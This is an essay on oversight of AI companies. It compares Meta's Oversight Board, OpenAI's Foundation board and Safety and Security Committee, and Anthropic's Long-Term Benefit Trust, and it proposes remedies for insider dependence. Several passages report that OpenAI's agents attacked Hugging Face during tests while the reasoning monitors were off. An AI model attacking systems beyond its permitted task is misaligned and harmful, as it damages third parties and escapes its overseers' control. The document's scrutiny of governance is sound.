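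Electoral politics probably explains most of the general shift. The industry's push for a lenient federal law was failing in Washington, as Bordelon reported, and voters were turning against data centres. Meanwhile, states had begun to agree on what a safety law should contain, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Once OpenAI couldn't get Congress to override the states, similar state laws were the closest it could get to a single national standard, so it may have changed its position while still pursuing the same goal.

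The exception came in late summer, when OpenAI asked for monitoring rules and endorsed bills it had previously declined to support. Lehane's explanation was that models had suddenly become much more capable, which is credible in this case because OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated it. But fear of what Congress might do after the attack would also have led OpenAI to make the same endorsements.

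This evidence suggests that Lehane changed OpenAI's methods more than its aims. The state-by-state plan and the attention to critics' funding are recognisably his. But the company had turned against binding rules before he ran policy, and it became more open to them when its circumstances changed.

The company's files could show whether that is right. Emails about SB 1047 from the first half of 2024 would show whether Makanju's team wanted to support the bill and whether Lehane, then in his earlier post, argued against it. If they disagreed and Lehane won, he mattered far more than the public record suggests. For the Illinois reversal, the date of the decision would be enough, because a decision made before the May meeting can't have been a response to it.

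Messages between Lehane, Brockman and Vlasto after August 2025 would show whether the separation from Leading the Future was real. Drafts of the July 21 statement, with their editors' names, would show whether communications staff cut facts that the engineers wanted to include or pushed for facts that the lawyers wanted to cut. At Anthropic, the useful record is any advice Amodei received before he refused the Pentagon, especially whether the policy staff told him to accept its terms.

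## Whether people from the industry can oversee it

Few people outside a company can demand the records that would settle such questions. Its directors can, and so can some of the committees and trusts that oversee its management, but their members often come from the company's leadership, its industry, or its investors and advisers. People disagree about whether such insider governance protects the public.

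The argument for drawing overseers from the industry is that they have to know what to ask. The monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models weren't running on the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A machine-learning researcher on the board might have asked about those monitors months earlier, while a retired judge might not have known they existed. Engineers may also tell a former colleague things they wouldn't put in a report to strangers.

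The argument against oversight by insiders is that they tend to share the company's interests, friends and assumptions. Overseers are financially dependent on the company if they gain or lose money with it. They are socially dependent if they like and trust the people they oversee and see the world as those people do. Their careers depend on the company if it gave them their last job or might give them their next one.

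If delaying a model by two months cut a company's value by 2%, a director with $5 million of its shares would lose about $100,000 by voting for the delay. A second director, without shares, may have known the chief executive for ten years and agree that the world is safer if this company stays ahead. A third may hope to join the company next year. Making the first director sell the shares would not remove the other two directors' reasons to oppose the delay.

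Social dependence is the hardest to detect because it feels like agreement to the people who have it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really believe their work is good for humanity. They may be right, but an overseer who shares their belief is unlikely to notice if it is wrong.

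### Four bodies compared

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each put some decisions under a body outside ordinary management. OpenAI has two such bodies, the OpenAI Foundation's board and that board's Safety and Security Committee.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI Foundation board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | Trustees chosen by Meta; Meta helped pick the first members | The board itself | The Foundation board | Existing trustees; Anthropic's board chose the first five |
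| Who pays? | Meta, through a trust it can't take back | The Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI | The company must supply reasonable resources | Anthropic gives trustees no shares |
| What can it demand to see? | Material on a case, though Meta has refused some | Company staff and research, within reason | Whatever the company's directors receive, through its chair | Notice of some major actions; Anthropic's Risk Reports |
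| What can it stop? | Meta's decision on a single post or account | A sale of the company or a change of mission; it can also remove directors | The release of a model | A few decisions directly; otherwise it must act through the directors it elects |
| Who can abolish or weaken it? | Meta, by not renewing the money | The board, by giving up its special shares | The Foundation board, after telling California | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |

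None of the four is independent in every row of the table. The Oversight Board's members had the least to fear from the company they judged, but they also had the narrowest powers. The Safety and Security Committee has the most useful power, but most of the directors who oversee it also sit on the company's board.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about posts, and the board began taking cases in October 2020. Its early members included a former prime minister of Denmark, a former editor of the Guardian and a former US federal judge, none of whom was a technology insider. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Under the board's charter, the trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision Meta dislikes.

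The board's rulings on individual posts and accounts bind Meta unless obeying them would break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply.

Its most famous case was the suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook suspended him indefinitely on January 7, 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and two weeks later asked the board to review the decision. In May the board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but wrong to do so indefinitely, because its rules contained no such penalty. The board wrote that "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities" by imposing a vague punishment and referring the case to the board. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. In June the company set the suspension at two years, and it let Trump back in early 2023.

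The board forced Facebook to act by stated rules, which was an achievement. But it deliberately left the hard decisions to Facebook, which chose the length of the suspension and later judged for itself whether Trump was still a danger.

The case also showed how little the board could find out. Of the 46 questions it sent Facebook, the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It wouldn't say how the news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, which was the question closest to the design of the product. Facebook also told the board that cross-check, a system of extra review for prominent users, covered only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from Frances Haugen's documents that the system covered 5.8 million users. The board's members were distinguished and financially secure, but they still learned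 the system's scale from the newspaper. The board complained that Facebook hadn't been "fully forthcoming".

Meta's record on the board's recommendations looks better. Facebook promised to carry out 15 of the 19 that came with the Trump ruling. By April 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations, and in its annual report for 2022 it classed about two-thirds as fully or partly implemented or in progress. That figure overstates Meta's record a little, because it counts promises the same as finished work and small changes of wording the same as expensive reforms.

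The Oversight Board's decisions bind Meta on individual cases but not on policy, so the board can do little if the company's founder wants different rules. Meta didn't need its consent in January 2025 to end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. In April, three months after the new rules took effect, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and asked it to assess their effects on human rights.

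### OpenAI's overlapping boards

OpenAI's arrangements come from a deal it made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed not to oppose its restructuring in return for promises about who would control the new company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.

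The Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. When the deal was signed, it held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, put the value close to $200 billion by September 2026. Even a Foundation director who owns no shares is running a charity whose grants depend on the company's success. To address this, the memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions.

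The more obvious problem is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation voted on whether to dismiss the company's directors for recklessness, most of those voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It also requires a majority of the company's board to be independent of management, but lets that board decide who counts as independent.

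In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both its boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are big enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, which is a mild form of financial dependence. A chief executive whose bank relies on OpenAI's models needs them to be dependable, and so may be stricter about some faults than a shareholder would be, but also wants the newest model on time. Vélez and Vince know how a regulated company controls risk, and Ellul and Yerramilli's study of American banks gives some reason to value that knowledge. But running a bank wouldn't help them tell whether an engineer was right about a strange test result.

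Other directors have closer ties to companies that deal with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. These interests make it harder for the people who hold them to judge whether a colleague's interests matter, though they don't show that anyone made a bad decision.

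In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. He is about as much of an insider as a safety researcher can be. He led research at OpenAI on aligning language models, then founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on AI safety for the US government. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

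Delaware and California had both required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director besides Zico Kolter who sat only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, since it came about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over safety. OpenAI can fairly answer that it met the deadline, and that a company interested only in publicity could have found someone less likely to cause trouble. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) requires at least two such directors, including the committee's chair, and doesn't restrict who the other may be. California's memorandum, however, asks for one "current" director of the Foundation in addition to the chair, and Christiano wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it. Even the critics accept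 that he satisfies the requirement, though.

Christiano's appointment shows both the benefit and the drawback of oversight by insiders. He would know to ask about the monitors. But METR, one of the outside groups that assess OpenAI's models, began as a team at his research centre, so he may have to judge the work of people he recruited. Almost anyone with his knowledge would have similar ties, because few people have done this kind of work.

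### The committee that can stop a release

On paper, the Safety and Security Committee is the strongest of the four bodies. The memorandum lets it require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter, its chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer. The company must give him everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. This is better than the 2025 framework described earlier, under which the committee requests information from the company's leadership.

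But Kolter is entitled only to what managers tell the directors, so that right doesn't help him learn about a problem they don't report. Not For Private Gain noted that in June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. Stopping a release wouldn't have helped, since the models were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. But the committee's remit also covers development, so it could have acted if it had known.

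There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Kolter had an interest in presenting his committee well, but he was under oath. No comparable account exists of Anthropic's Trust delaying a model. Without knowing which models Kolter meant or how long the delays were, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI accepted an expensive delay or only waited a few days for results.

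The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors could fix that, and the company couldn't refuse. Nine of those directors also sit on the board of the company, which would bear the expense.

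California provides a check that the other bodies lack. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it. This gives a public official some power to make OpenAI keep its promises, but no say in whether a model is safe. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the overall result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

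### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic designed the Trust to remove financial dependence. Trustees own no shares in the company, and the Trust's special share pays nothing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate share gives the seven co-founders together 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four directors after the November listing and the general vote decides the other three. Amazon and Google, which each own more than 13% of the company, have no vote on general matters.

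The Trust's influence is mostly indirect. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Trust must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, but to block an ordinary release, it would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That might take weeks, so the Trust is better suited to changing a company's direction than to stopping an imminent launch.

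The Trust's directors can temporarily lose their majority on the board. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by others, and under the charter in force at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). So for about five months the Trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board if Amodei disagreed with them. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

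A supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without its consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in 2023, because the structure was an experiment and might need correcting. It said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders might use this power, because the details were secret. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Investors acting alone probably couldn't. This protects the Trust from pressure for profits, but the people whose judgement it is supposed to check could still overrule it.

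Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement that governs the Trust, according to the legal scholars and lawyers who helped design it. No public official has the role at Anthropic that California's attorney general has at OpenAI.

The trustees have changed a lot since 2023. The first five included Christiano and Zachary Robinson, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and several of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to it. When Robinson left in January 2026, he said the company "remains in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". He may well be right, but someone who shared the leaders' outlook would probably have thought so even if it were false.

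By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. They are probably less tied to the AI safety world than the first group was, and more of their reputation comes from outside it. But none has made a career of AI safety research, which the S-1 lists first among the kinds of expertise the Trust should have. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic seems to have given up technical knowledge to get trustees with more social distance from the field, roughly the opposite of what OpenAI did when it appointed Christiano.

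Even Stubbs had dealt with Anthropic before. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI and helped it secure access to Claude, and that he joined the Trust less than three weeks after Harvard announced he was leaving the advisory role. Helping a university get a product is a weak tie. That tie would matter more if he were still choosing between Anthropic and its rivals, and he does remain on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

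### From the Trust to the management

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to helping run it. The Trust appointed him on January 21, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and he left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*). Anthropic announced the new job on August 4, just over six months after he became a trustee.

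Cuéllar had to give up his seat on the Trust before becoming an executive at Anthropic, because trustees must be independent of management. No other restriction is known to have applied to his move. Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust don't mention a waiting period before a trustee can take a job at the company, or a duty to withdraw from the Trust's work while discussing one. The trust agreement may contain such rules, but it was still unpublished in October.

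Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a job at Anthropic is a clear case of career dependence, though not of misconduct. While he was a trustee, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, to Anthropic's board. The board oversees Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who also chairs the board and is now Cuéllar's boss. If he already hoped to work for her, he had a reason to prefer directors she would like, but nothing suggests that he did. When he joined the Trust, he had already announced plans to return to Stanford that July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, so he probably didn't expect to end up at Anthropic. It would still help to know when the talks about the job began and what he worked on after that.

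The example set by the move may have harmed the Trust more than anything Cuéllar did. Future trustees now know that the company may offer one of them a senior job within months. Even a trustee who isn't greedy may reasonably wonder, before asking for an awkward document, whether the company will remember the request.

A more favourable reading is that Anthropic gained an executive who had spent half a year learning how its overseers think and can tell colleagues when the Trust will object to something. But he would also have found out if the Trust had been weak and friendly.

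### Matt Clifford and ARIA

In Britain, a similar conflict led to a resignation announcement in less than a week. Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. In early September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, in charge of its relations with governments outside North America, and said he would keep the ARIA post. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

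Clifford had offered to stay out of decisions that concerned Anthropic, but critics thought this was much too narrow. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) objected that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about the value and plans of British companies, some of which Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. Staying out of decisions about Anthropic doesn't make a chair forget what they have already read about these companies.

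Five days after starting at Anthropic, Clifford announced that he would step down as chair so that his new job wouldn't become "a distraction". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since he could have resigned under pressure without being asked. MPs still wanted to see the assessments that had cleared the arrangement.

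The resignation didn't end the conflict immediately, because Clifford agreed to stay as interim chair for six months, keeping the access that openDemocracy had complained about. Six months may be a sensible period for finding a successor, but the delay doesn't address the concern about confidential information.

ARIA funds research and doesn't regulate Anthropic, so Clifford was never the company's overseer. The case is still useful because his move was reviewed, presumably by people who had thought about the problem. They accepted a safeguard that suited decisions about Anthropic but missed the broader value of his knowledge and contacts. openDemocracy's main complaint was that British start-ups would now be competing for public contracts against someone with the phone number of every official who mattered. He would still have had those contacts if he had left ARIA a year earlier.

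### Waiting periods

The simplest remedy for career dependence is to bar overseers from working for the company for a time after they leave that role. Companies usually want to fill senior posts soon, so they are less likely to promise one to someone who can't start for a year. Under a one-year rule, Cuéllar couldn't have joined Anthropic's management before August 2027.

The drawback is that good candidates may turn down a part-time seat that rules out a full-time job. The Trust had two vacancies before Stubbs joined, so this is a real concern. A milder rule would require trustees to disclose any job talks at once and take no further part in the Trust's decisions. This would address the worst case, in which a trustee votes while negotiating, but it wouldn't cover a trustee who hopes for a job and hasn't begun talks.

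To find out whether a waiting period works, researchers would need the voting records of trustees who later joined the company. They could check whether those trustees sided with management more often than their colleagues did, and whether the gap closed after the rule took effect. With five trustees this could take decades, so pooling records from many companies would be more realistic.

Waiting periods are less effective against former officials' connections. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists lost income when the senator they had worked for left office, which suggests that a connection keeps its value for about as long as the politician stays in power. A one-year ban on lobbying would make little difference to someone whose friends will be ministers for four more years.

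### Outside audit

Auditors can supply the knowledge that outside directors lack, but the company they examine often chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a solution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 study of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

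The experiment is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Whether the same reforms would work as well for AI is less certain. Experts disagree about how to test whether a model is deceptive, while measuring smoke from a chimney is a settled technique. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, but only a few groups can assess a frontier model, and many of their staff know people at the companies.

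OpenAI chose the four groups that carry out its embedded assessments. Anthropic's Trust can demand an outside review and reject the company's choice of reviewers, which is closer to the Gujarat arrangement. A regulator could go further by assigning the assessors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. It could then test them as the researchers did, by hiding known faults in some models and checking whether the assessors report them. The change is worth making if assigned assessors catch more of the faults than assessors chosen by the companies.

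### Separate staff

A part-time committee that relies on managers for its information will mostly learn what managers think it should know. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hire a few researchers who answer to Kolter and can read incident logs without asking permission. This would cost very little compared with training a model. Not every director would need to be an expert, so OpenAI could appoint more people from outside the industry.

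The best measure of such a team would be how often it told the committee about a problem before management did. If it never did so in a busy year, either the managers were unusually open or the team was another form of symbolic compliance. OpenAI could use the Hugging Face attack to set a baseline by disclosing when the committee first heard of the June warnings.

Separate staff would also have their own careers to protect. A good researcher could earn far more at the company than working for a charity's committee, and might not want to annoy a likely future employer. A waiting period before staff could join the company would help, but it would also make them harder to hire.

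### Directors without equity

Directors who own no shares can vote for an expensive delay without losing money themselves. Anthropic's trustees own none, but the directors they elect, who make the decisions, may. At OpenAI, owning no shares is only a partial safeguard, because the Foundation's charitable spending depends on the value of its stake. A director with no personal interest in the share price may still be reluctant to approve a delay that would take billions from a fund for curing diseases.

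If holding equity affects how directors vote, those who hold it would vote against costly safety measures more often than those who don't. If the two groups vote the same way, taking away the shares was probably not enough, and friendship or shared assumptions may explain more of their votes. Votes on cheap measures would provide little evidence either way.

OpenAI could make a related comparison among its current directors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve the company, while Kolter and Christiano don't. If those two often favour delays that the other nine oppose, keeping directors off the company's board changes how they judge a risk. The public would then also know that two such directors out of 11 are too few.
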